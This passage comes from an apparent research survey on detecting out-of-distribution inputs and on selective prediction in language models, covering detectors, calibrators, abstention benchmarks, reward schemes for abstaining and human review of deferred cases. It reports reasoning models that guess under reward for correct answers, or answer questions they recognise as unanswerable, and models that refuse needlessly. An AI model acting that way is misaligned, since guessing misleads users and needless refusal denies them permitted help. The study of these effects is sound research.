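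| **Detector misses the shift** | Fiction, for a model trained on *Slate* articles (AUROC 60.6%, accuracy 84.3%) | Antonyms, for a model trained on MNLI (AUROC 4.5%; six models from 2018 scored 6–36%) |

Abstaining on detected inputs helps only in the top right cell. It would withhold about 17 correct answers for every wrong one on the Yelp reviews, and almost all the errors on the antonyms would remain.

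HANS is the only one of the eight challenge datasets that clearly belongs in the top right cell, but the detector may have recognised the style of sentences like "The doctor near the actor danced", regardless of whether the word-overlap rule fails on them. Arora and colleagues attribute the dataset's shift to its templates and syntax. A detector of style would also flag the HANS pairs where the rule gives the right answer, since they come from similar templates. A passive sentence in a customer's ordinary message could lead the model to make the same error without looking unusual.

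### Later detectors for text

Both scores were simple, and later detectors have improved on them considerably for ordinary shifts. Many use embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text internally. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) compared eight detectors on RoBERTa classifiers. One of the best was the nearest-neighbour method, which measures how far a text's embedding is from those of the most similar training examples. For a classifier trained on IMDB, it recognised Yelp reviews as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 76.0% for confidence.

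Arora and colleagues had reported 67.1% for confidence on the same two datasets. The two papers' results differ by 18 points with SST-2 as the training data and Yelp as the OOD data, although both used the base version of RoBERTa. Details of training and sampling evidently matter, so a small difference between detectors in separate papers is weak evidence that one is better.

Baran and colleagues also made nonsense headlines by shuffling words from all the headlines in a news category. A person would notice the problem at once, but the nearest-neighbour method reached only 67.6%, and confidence 59.0%. This suggests that the methods may also struggle with challenge inputs whose difficulty lies in word order, such as the two pairs about the actor and the judge, which contain exactly the same words. However, these classifiers sorted news by topic, which hardly depends on word order, and an NLI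 classifier may represent word order better.

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning made background shifts harder to detect but semantic shifts easier. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from the centre of the nearest class, taking into account how much the training data vary in each direction. When they used embeddings from after fine-tuning instead of before, the average AUROC fell from 93% to 72% on background shifts and rose from 74% to 89% on semantic ones.

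To find out why, Chen and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could use the embeddings to predict a sentence's length or tell whether neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, both the classifier and the detection of background shifts got worse. The fine-tuned model seems to discard information it does not need to predict the labels. Their remedy, GNOME, puts the two distances on a common scale and averages them. Its false-alarm rate was on average about 8 points lower than the best earlier method's.

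Detectors can also compare a text's probability under a fine-tuned language model with its probability under the more general model that preceded it, as Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. In principle, this should help with repetition, because both models assign a repeated phrase a high probability. Suppose fine-tuning on MNLI raises the typical probability of a word from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 in an ordinary pair, but only from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6 in an antonym pair. The antonym pair is still the more probable text, but its probability rose by a factor of 1.3 per word instead of 2. A detector that uses the ratio of the two probabilities would therefore rank the antonym pair as less typical.

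*AP-OOD*, the 2026 method from the example about news and recipes, addresses another weakness of averages. Suppose the two words of every ordinary text have the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while those of an OOD text have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot tell them apart. AP-OOD instead learns which words to give weight to.

For a model that summarises BBC news, the method's average AUROC was 98.9% on four other kinds of text, compared with 88.4% for the Mahalanobis distance on averaged embeddings. It did much worse on English-to-French translation. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary inputs, it missed 70% of the OOD ones, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. Attention to single words might help it notice a phrase like "and true is true", but the paper's main experiments do not test this.

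Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) come closest to using a challenge dataset in *At the Edge of Understanding*, because they study misspellings. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a language model's internal state from a small number of components. Their score rises when the rebuilt state is inaccurate or requires components that were rarely active in training. A component active on 1% of the training examples has a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6, while one active on half of them has a weight of zero.

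Putting one wrong character in every word activated nearly 30% more components in a small language model trained on children's stories without typing errors. Suresh and colleagues then misspelled 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 86% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. GPT-5-thinking-nano's reasoning mostly showed that it had detected the errors, so detecting an unusual input did not fully prevent wrong answers.

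Other work uses OOD scores as selectors by having them predict which answers are wrong. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each word a language model writes as a choice from its vocabulary. They measure how close the model's internal state is to the point where it would have produced a different word, and average this distance over the answer. On common-sense questions put to Llama 3.2 3B, the best version of this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 69%, compared with 63% for the perplexity of the answer.

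This improves on perplexity, but the score still depends on the model's uncertainty. If a heuristic makes the model clearly favor the wrong word, its internal state will be far from that boundary and the answer will look safe.

None of these papers includes HANS, the Stress Test or the edited film reviews in its main experiments. Arora and colleagues' results therefore remain the most direct evidence on challenge inputs, even though both their detectors are out of date. Better detectors might do well on the rule-based sets, since the oracle needed only word lists, but the edited reviews would be a harder test.

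### Uncertainty, distance and being OOD

Li and colleagues argue that improving the usual scores will not solve the problem of detecting OOD inputs, because an OOD input may cause neither uncertainty between the known labels nor an unusual embedding, and an ordinary input can cause both.

Their evidence comes mostly from images. Photographs that contain several objects leave a classifier unsure which label to give, although they come from the same collection as its training data. Confidence separated these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. To test embeddings, they trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 54%.

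They also tested a BART language model fine-tuned on MNLI. At thresholds that accepted 95% of MNLI pairs, four scores based on the classifier's outputs missed at least 95% of SNLI pairs and between 83% and 88% of pairs from QNLI, a set based on questions about Wikipedia. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, but its main text puts the QNLI rate above 92%. SNLI differs only mildly from MNLI, and Arora and colleagues' MNLI classifier lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on it, so many of the SNLI misses may have been harmless.

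Perplexity doesn't depend on labels, but Li and colleagues object to it as well. A detector should estimate the probability that an input is OOD given its content. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*), and a language model trained on ordinary inputs estimates only *p*(*x*).

They illustrate this with a single number that is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for ordinary inputs, a mean of 2 for OOD inputs and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs treats −2 and +2 as equally suspicious, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model, with a mean far below zero, treats higher numbers as more suspicious and reaches 92%. The perfect model is worse at detecting OOD inputs because it contains no information about where they lie.

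Li and colleagues argue that measuring typicality instead, so that texts can also be suspicious for being too probable, may not solve the problem of repetition, because the result depends on which property has to be typical. For example, in data with many independent features that each vary around zero, a point with every feature at exactly zero has a typical average but a highly untypical distance from the centre. Choosing between these two properties requires some idea of what the OOD inputs will be like.

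Their objection also applies to groups of separately trained models. As training data grow, the models converge on the same answers, but OOD inputs still exist. Groups of models can still help find questions that the training data leave open, but that is a different task from detecting OOD inputs.

There appears to be no direct published reply to this critique, but some of the results on text limit how far it applies. Perplexity did detect HANS, and the embeddings that Chen and colleagues took from before fine-tuning contain information that a classifier trained only on its own labels would not need to learn. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps. But in their tests on difficult OOD images, even a very large image model had more than 5% error that no detector using its features could have removed. The comparison of a general and a fine-tuned language model also fits their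 argument, because the general model roughly approximates the missing numerator. The approximation is good only if the general model's training text resembles the OOD inputs.

They conclude that developers should first decide whether a model should detect a shift or perform well despite it. For mild background shifts, they favour the second aim. The Yelp result supports this, since the classifier handled those reviews as well as its own test data. They also found that the two aims can conflict. Training an image classifier to be uncertain on a large set of unrelated pictures made it better at detecting most new kinds of object, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%.

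### What counts as OOD for a large language model

A model trained on much of the web has no obvious reference distribution, so it is hard to say which inputs are OOD for it. *AP-OOD* lists practical obstacles: developers often keep the training data secret, the data are so broad that OOD examples are hard to find, and training in several phases makes it unclear which data define what is normal. Suresh and colleagues trained their own small model on clean stories partly to be sure that misspellings were OOD for it.

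Access to the training text would not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues point out that the collections are too large to process in full and too varied for a small sample to represent. Their detector needs the model's average internal state over the training data, so they substituted a value calculated from the model's weights. This worked better than estimating the average from the training questions of the test they were using (66.1% against 62.8%).

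Absence from the training text is also a poor guide to difficulty. The inference items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis based on newly written Wikipedia pages were not in the models' training text, but the models still correctly answered at least 93% of those without known cues. They also found most of the premises from the early rounds of ANLI in the pretraining text they searched, yet models do much worse on ANLI than on MNLI.

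Some shifts leave the text unchanged. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to express disapproval and becomes slang for approval. A model that learned the old meaning will misread a sentence that uses the new one, even though the sentence may be worded exactly like one in its training data. A score based on how unusual the wording is could not detect such a shift.

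A more workable approach is to choose the reference set deliberately. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt as in-distribution if it resembles a set of about 40,000 safe and helpful prompts, whatever the language model was trained on. The system compares a new prompt's embedding with its neighbours in this set and flags prompts that do not fit, without having seen any harmful examples. On one collection of offensive posts, it caught 95% of them while flagging 2% of the safe prompts, compared with 75% for the best specialised safety model.

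Some of this success may be due to style. The harmful texts came from sources such as collections of social media posts, while the safe ones were mostly instructions to an assistant, so the system could partly have been telling them apart by how they were written. But Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer unnecessary refusals than traditional methods on a benchmark that tests for them, which suggests that the system does more than recognise style.

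A hospital could do something similar, with the patient messages it has tested its model on as the reference set. A flag would mean that a message differs from the tested ones, which is a good reason for a person to look at it. But the model could still fail on a message that isn't flagged. The question about walking or driving to the car wash has ordinary words, a familiar topic and correct spelling, yet most of the models in Wunderlich's test got it wrong on the first attempt.

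## Experiments in which models abstain

A selector only has to predict errors, so it could in principle withhold the answer to a question like the one about the car wash, even if the wording is ordinary. Some researchers add a selector to a trained model, and others train the model itself to decline to answer.

### Choosing which questions to answer

Kamath and colleagues tested a BERT model trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each test mixed 4,000 new SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which cover news, trivia and other material. The model gave the exact answer to 81% of the SQuAD questions and, on average, 39% of the others.

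Confidence is a poor guide in such a mixture because the same value corresponds to different accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions. At 60% confidence, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other datasets. Any single threshold therefore accepts too many answers to unfamiliar questions.

To correct for this, they trained a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It uses the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from a second dataset, always different from the one used in the test. A developer would therefore need some unfamiliar questions, but not the ones that users will ask.

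| What decides whether to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Withheld answers that were right, at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar questions | 37.9% | 14.3% | 48% |
| Confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% | 41% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 37% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% | 34% |
| Perfect selector | 74.9% | 66.6% | 0% |

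The last column follows from the model's overall accuracy of 59.9% on the mixture. A system that answers 56.1% of questions with 80% accuracy answers 44.9% of all questions correctly, so it withholds correct answers to another 15.0%. A perfect selector would give all the correct answers and add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the answers given, so it would answer 59.9 / 0.8, or 74.9%, of the questions.

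The first row is the closest to what Arora, Huang and He proposed in 2021. The detector had the same form, features and training data as the calibrator, but it was trained to tell SQuAD questions from the others instead of right answers from wrong ones. It did worse than plain confidence, and nearly half of the answers it withheld were right. A better detector would not have helped much. Even with a perfect one, if the model answered all the SQuAD questions and then others at random until accuracy fell to 80%, coverage would reach only about 51%.

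The 80% target is an average over both kinds of question. Of the answers that the calibrator let through, 89% were right on SQuAD questions but only 60% on the others. For someone who asked only unfamiliar questions, the system would be much less reliable than its overall accuracy suggests.

The calibrator also worked best when its second dataset resembled the one in the test. For example, TriviaQA helped with SearchQA, and both use snippets from web pages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. This suggests that a calibrator may also struggle with challenge inputs that demand a skill the model lacks. Passage length was the most useful single feature, perhaps partly because it differs between datasets, but it would not help with the pair about the actor and the judge.

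### Selectors on challenge datasets

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) report the most direct test on challenge data in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They compared selectors for BERT on 17 datasets for NLI, question answering and duplicate question detection. Their adversarial NLI data combine HANS, the NLI Stress Test and two similar collections.

Besides plain confidence, they tried three methods. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model up to 30 times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Label smoothing trains the model on slightly softened labels to make it less overconfident. The third method was a calibrator, built in three versions: two used features such as sentence length and the predicted label, and one used the full text.

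Varshney and colleagues summarise each method by the area under its risk-coverage curve. This is the error rate among answered inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For models trained on MNLI, the results were:

| Selector | MNLI | Other ordinary NLI data | Adversarial NLI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 5.5 | 16.5 | 28.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 runs | 4.9 | 16.2 | 29.2 |
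| Label smoothing | 5.2 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| Calibrator, yes-or-no target | 5.2 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Calibrator, graded target | 5.3 | 14.8 | 29.7 |
| Calibrator that reads the text | 13.5 | 26.1 | 35.8 |

Most of the methods beat plain confidence on MNLI, and the two simpler calibrators also beat it on other ordinary data, but none beat it on the adversarial data. The paper states that every method was worse than confidence on adversarial data in general, but its detailed results contain small exceptions. Label smoothing scored 31.7 against 32.4 for confidence with models trained on SNLI, and dropout scored 33.1 against 33.7 on question answering. These differences are too small to change the conclusion that no method is reliably better.

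The calibrators may have failed because they learned patterns specific to the ordinary data. On one NLI dataset, the model was right 94% of the time when it answered entailment and 76% of the time when it answered neutral, and the calibrators learned to trust its entailment answers more. If something similar happened on MNLI, it would hurt the calibrators on HANS, where BERT's typical mistake is to answer entailment. Varshney and colleagues suggest that dropout failed because the versions of the model it averages were often wrong on adversarial inputs.

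The results for duplicate questions are even worse. The adversarial pairs come from PAWS, a dataset made by scrambling words to produce sentences with nearly the same vocabulary but different meanings. When a model trained on questions from the website Quora abstained based on plain confidence, its average error rate was 61% on these pairs, compared with 2% on ordinary Quora questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so abstaining on low-confidence answers did not protect against this failure.

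The experiment has two limitations. The NLI figures average several adversarial datasets, so a method could have done well on HANS and badly elsewhere. The calibrators were also trained only on held-out examples from the original training distribution. Kamath and colleagues had found that adding a second dataset helps, and the obvious next step would be to train a calibrator on the Stress Test and test it on HANS.

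### Questions that nobody could answer

Work on large language models has mostly studied abstaining for a different reason, which is that the question has no definite answer. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. One question gives a dog's prescription as 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give her, but leaves out her weight. The researchers also made new questions by deleting the information that precedes the final question in mathematics and science problems.

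One study measured how often models declined to answer when they should, counting a caveat or a request for details as declining. The best models declined nearly every time on one set of questions with unknown answers, but most models struggled with questions that had missing information or false premises. Versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed about equally well. A smaller language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are not reliable.

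Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics, where their accuracy had improved. Letting one of them reason for longer generally raised its accuracy further but did not improve abstention, and sometimes reduced it. The likely cause is the reward used in training. If only correct final answers are rewarded, a model gets more reward by occasionally guessing right than by saying "I don't know."

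The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, but some newer reasoning models also have trouble abstaining. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that open reasoning models, including ones from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1 families, had more trouble abstaining than versions trained to follow instructions. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

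Models often seem to notice that a question can't be answered, then answer it anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" to unsolvable problems. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of them. Some attempts ran out of space while the model went over the same difficulty repeatedly. When the researchers interrupted these attempts and asked for an immediate answer, the models abstained at some point in more than half the cases.

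Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states. By the end of the reasoning, it usually distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones with more than 80% accuracy. They used its predictions to decide when to steer a model towards abstaining. For Qwen3-14B, abstention on the unsolvable problems rose from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on the solvable ones fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%.

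Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones, whereas models tended to write more. Yet the models usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning. The researchers therefore added a training penalty for reasoning that continued after the model had established whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, with little effect on answerable questions. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, which makes the task easier than abstaining in a new setting.

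### Unanswerable questions and missed answers

A model can recognise the question about the dog's medicine as unanswerable without knowing anything about its own weaknesses, because a careful reading shows that the weight is missing. To abstain correctly on the pair about the actor and the judge, however, a model has to predict that it will misread a passive sentence. If it checked that pair for missing information, it would find none, which could even make it more confident.

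Kamath and colleagues tested whether the ability to recognize unanswerable questions goes together with the ability to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. They trained BERT on a version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions, then measured how well a calibrator could choose which of its answers to give on the usual mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The area under the risk-coverage curve barely changed, from 18.5 to 18.4. They also used the calibrator's confidence to identify unanswerable questions, which scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for the simplest baseline.

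That was a small model from before the current generation, and the two abilities may be more closely related in larger ones. Still, a good score on AbstentionBench is only weak evidence that a model would abstain on challenge inputs, and a bad score is only weak evidence that it wouldn't. A model that answers a question from which a necessary weight is missing might still abstain on arithmetic, where it is unreliable.

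Some inputs fall between the two kinds, such as the car wash question, whose right answer depends on an unstated condition. Rewarding a model for stopping once it finds no missing information could help or harm on such questions, which Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

If models guess because of how they are rewarded, changing the reward should make them guess less. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and an intermediate value *c* for abstaining. (The first author is not the Arora of the 2021 paper on OOD texts.) To maximize its expected reward, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than *c*, which is Chow's rule with α = 1 − *c*.

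Policy-gradient training, the usual method, often fails to find this strategy. It has the model produce several responses to a question, then makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Early in training, a model may succeed so rarely that abstaining earns more reward than trying. The model then abstains more and more, and soon makes so few real attempts that it has almost nothing to learn from.

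A simplified calculation shows how weak the signal becomes. Suppose *c* is 0.4, and the model abstains on a question 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and fails 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.98, or 0.402. If three adjustable scores determine the three probabilities through a softmax, the gradient that raises the score for success is:

*p*(success) × (1 − average reward) = 0.01 × 0.598 ≈ 0.006

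In a maze task where the model could either reach a goal or retreat to a safe square, one standard method led the model to always retreat when *c* was 0.3 or more. At 0.1, the model almost never retreated. Only a narrow range between these values gave a useful mixture of the two behaviours.

Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises:

(1 − *c*) × log *p*(success) + *c* × log(1 − *p*(error))

The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. In the same example, the gradient on the score for success is about 0.59, roughly 100 times as large, so a model that nearly always abstains can still learn to solve problems.

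Maximising this formula can lead a model to guess where Chow's rule would have it abstain. Suppose a model has a fixed chance *s* of being right when it attempts a question, and training affects only how often it tries. If *s* is at least *c*, the formula's value is highest when the model always tries. Otherwise, it is highest when the model tries a share (1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*) of questions. With *c* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.1, the model would guess 22% of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it would always abstain.

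The mathematics experiments used small Qwen3 models. The researchers trained each model with five values of *c* at once and added an instruction to every problem telling the model how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model answered every problem at the least cautious setting, its success rate fell from about 21% to 18%, and at the most cautious setting it abstained on about 73% of the problems and got roughly two-thirds of its answers right, up from one in five.

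That is a large improvement, although Chow's rule with *c* at 0.8 would require each answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right. The model's confidence estimates may have been wrong, or it may have kept guessing occasionally, as the formula allows.

Abstaining can increase success. In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, training with *c* at 0.5 lowered errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4%. The researchers suggest that learning to avoid risky moves kept the model in winnable positions.

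They also ran AbstentionBench on a model trained only on mathematics. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it declined with the share of its refusals that were appropriate, rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the instruction became more cautious. An ordinary instruction-following model of the same size scored 0.590. This may show some transfer from hard questions to unanswerable ones, but F1 can rise just because a model abstains more. If half the questions were unanswerable, a model that declined every question would score 0.667.

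### Better choices or better answers

A model may make fewer errors after training because it has become better at abstaining when it would be wrong, or just because it can answer more questions correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* by comparing methods that answer the same share of questions.

Suppose a model originally gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a selector withholds 30 answers, of which 25 are wrong. That leaves 15 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 21%. If training also corrects a net 4 of the remaining errors, the risk falls to 11 in 70, or 16%. The general formula is:

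risk = *r*₀ / *C* − *G*(answers) − ((1 − *C*) / *C*) × *G*(choices)

Here *r*₀ is the original error rate and *C* is the coverage. *G*(answers) is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, which is 4/70 in the example. *G*(choices) is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong, which is 25/30 in the example.

They applied this to TruthRL, which trains a model with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. On average across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL-trained model declined, and 84.6% of those that a selector added to the original model declined. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

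The selector in this comparison used semantic entropy, a measure of how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. A selector that used only the probability of the answer did much worse, at 59.5%. The confidence estimate therefore matters a great deal, but with a good one, training the model to abstain did not further improve the choice of which answers to withhold.

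Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and added a selector afterwards. At the same coverage, their best version had a risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other training methods, though TruthRL did at least as well in 10 of 27 comparisons. A developer can also change a separate selector's threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage hardly moved even when the researchers retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining. GracefulRL's written instructions are another way to control how cautious a model is, but the two papers did not compare their methods with each other.

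A smaller experiment also favours selectors. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers. Compared with using the original model's own adjusted confidence, this selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement, possibly because it used only 504 questions.

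The selector did not transfer well. Terven and colleagues fitted its probabilities on TriviaQA and left them unchanged for NQ-Open, where it did better than plain confidence but scored worse overall than a system that never answered. Both datasets consist of short factual questions in English, so the change was much milder than the one from MNLI to HANS. Some of the apparent errors may have been valid answers missing from the answer key.

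None of these papers from September and October 2026 tests its method on HANS, the Stress Test or a similar challenge dataset. GracefulRL's experiments cover mazes, mathematics, Minesweeper and AbstentionBench, and the papers comparing training with selectors use factual questions. Semantic entropy may also have difficulty with challenge datasets, because it depends on a model giving different answers when it is wrong. A model that follows a heuristic may give the same wrong answer every time, as many models did when asked repeatedly about the car wash.

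Rewards for abstaining have a similar weakness, because a model learns to abstain on inputs like those it gets wrong during training. With *c* at 0.8, a model that relies on word overlap receives an average reward of 0.89 for answering an MNLI pair with complete overlap and 0.8 for abstaining. Training would therefore teach it to answer such pairs, and it would then answer the HANS pairs too.

### Unequal benefits

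Abstaining can improve a model's average accuracy while barely improving its accuracy on the inputs where it is weakest. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets where models rely on a misleading cue. In one of these, MNLI, the cue is the presence of negation words. They divided its sentence pairs into six groups by the correct label and whether such words were present.

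When the selector withheld the least confident half of BERT's answers, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In CelebA, a set of photographs of faces in which gender is a misleading cue for hair colour, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because the model was more likely to be wrong about photographs in that group when it was more confident.

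Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence score when its answer is right and the negative of that score when its answer is wrong. The score is zero when a model choosing between two labels is completely unsure. A threshold removes every answer whose margin is close to zero. This removes proportionally more wrong answers than right ones if most margins in a group are well above zero, and proportionally more right answers than wrong ones if most are below zero.

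For example, suppose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the system withholds answers with a confidence score below 1. Accuracy then rises from 84% to 96% in a group with an average margin of 1, but falls from 31% to 18% in a group with an average margin of −0.5. The second group resembles the half of HANS where the heuristics fail and BERT was usually wrong. With a stricter threshold, the system could answer fewer of those inputs and get an even larger share of its answers wrong.

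Models can be least accurate on the groups that matter most. In one dataset of chest X-rays, models had to recognise fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a tube. A model can learn to look for the tube, and then fail on patients who have the fluid but have not yet been treated. Abstaining sometimes raised accuracy slightly on the group in this dataset where models did worst, and sometimes lowered it.

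Training the model to perform about equally well on all groups largely solved the problem, and abstaining then improved accuracy on every group. This training method requires group labels in the training data, so the developer must already know which cue is misleading.

### People who take over

Calculations of the benefit of abstaining usually assume that people are as accurate on the cases a model passes to them as they are on other cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption by asking people whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. In the camera project's past records, individual volunteers agreed with the consensus on 96% of photographs. In the experiment, 198 people saw only photographs on which a model had abstained, and they were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing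 about the model.

Some of this drop is due to how the cases were selected. The photographs on which the model abstained were often hard for people too, and the researchers had chosen ones on which the model was right exactly half the time. A company that used average human accuracy to estimate the benefit of human review would greatly overestimate it. Challenge inputs may be an exception, at least for experts, since the linguists who tried HANS made few mistakes on it.

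The message shown with a case also affects people's accuracy, which rose to 61.9% when they learned that the model had abstained but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people in this condition recognised the case as difficult and concentrated harder. Seeing the prediction lowered accuracy overall from 60.2% to 57.8%, because some predictions were wrong. On photographs with wrong predictions, people who saw the prediction without learning that the model had abstained were 41.9% accurate, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. A system that abstains should therefore probably hide its prediction, though the researchers warn that the effect may differ for other tasks and for experts.

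A later experiment found a less welcome effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 doctors and other clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and a model gave a separate prediction for each condition. In some cases, the system withheld predictions that were probably wrong and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

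For conditions where the model was likely to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the model and 50% of the time with its predictions. Withholding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then failed to treat conditions that needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked without any model. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before.

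Perhaps some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat these patients may be more harmful than treating them unnecessarily. A count of correct decisions would not reflect this difference, because it gives both mistakes the same weight. The selector in this study was also unrealistically good. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real selector would let through some of the wrong predictions that had reduced accuracy to 50%.

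### Needless refusals and lost ability

How often a system refuses needlessly depends on both the selector and the questions. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the original model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions their selector withheld, against roughly a third of those withheld by Kamath and colleagues' calibrator. Answering too readily was the larger problem for the models tested on AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues found that these models seldom declined answerable questions, and that a prompt describing when to abstain increased appropriate refusals without adding many needless ones.

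Challenge inputs could reverse this, as with the altered competition problems that Claude Opus 4.6 mostly refused to process. Those refusals were appropriate if the model would have failed on the problems, but they lost many correct answers if it would have solved most of them. A test that records only refusals cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to know how the model would have answered.

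Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to assess themselves reduced their ability even more in science than in mathematics. In science, the models kept on average only 20% of their original performance. Some learned to predict which problems the original model could have solved but could no longer solve those problems themselves.

A model can also answer about the right number of questions but pick the wrong ones. After one kind of fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems itself and delegate the rest, which was close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to delegate were right. If it had never delegated, 81.8% of them would have been right.
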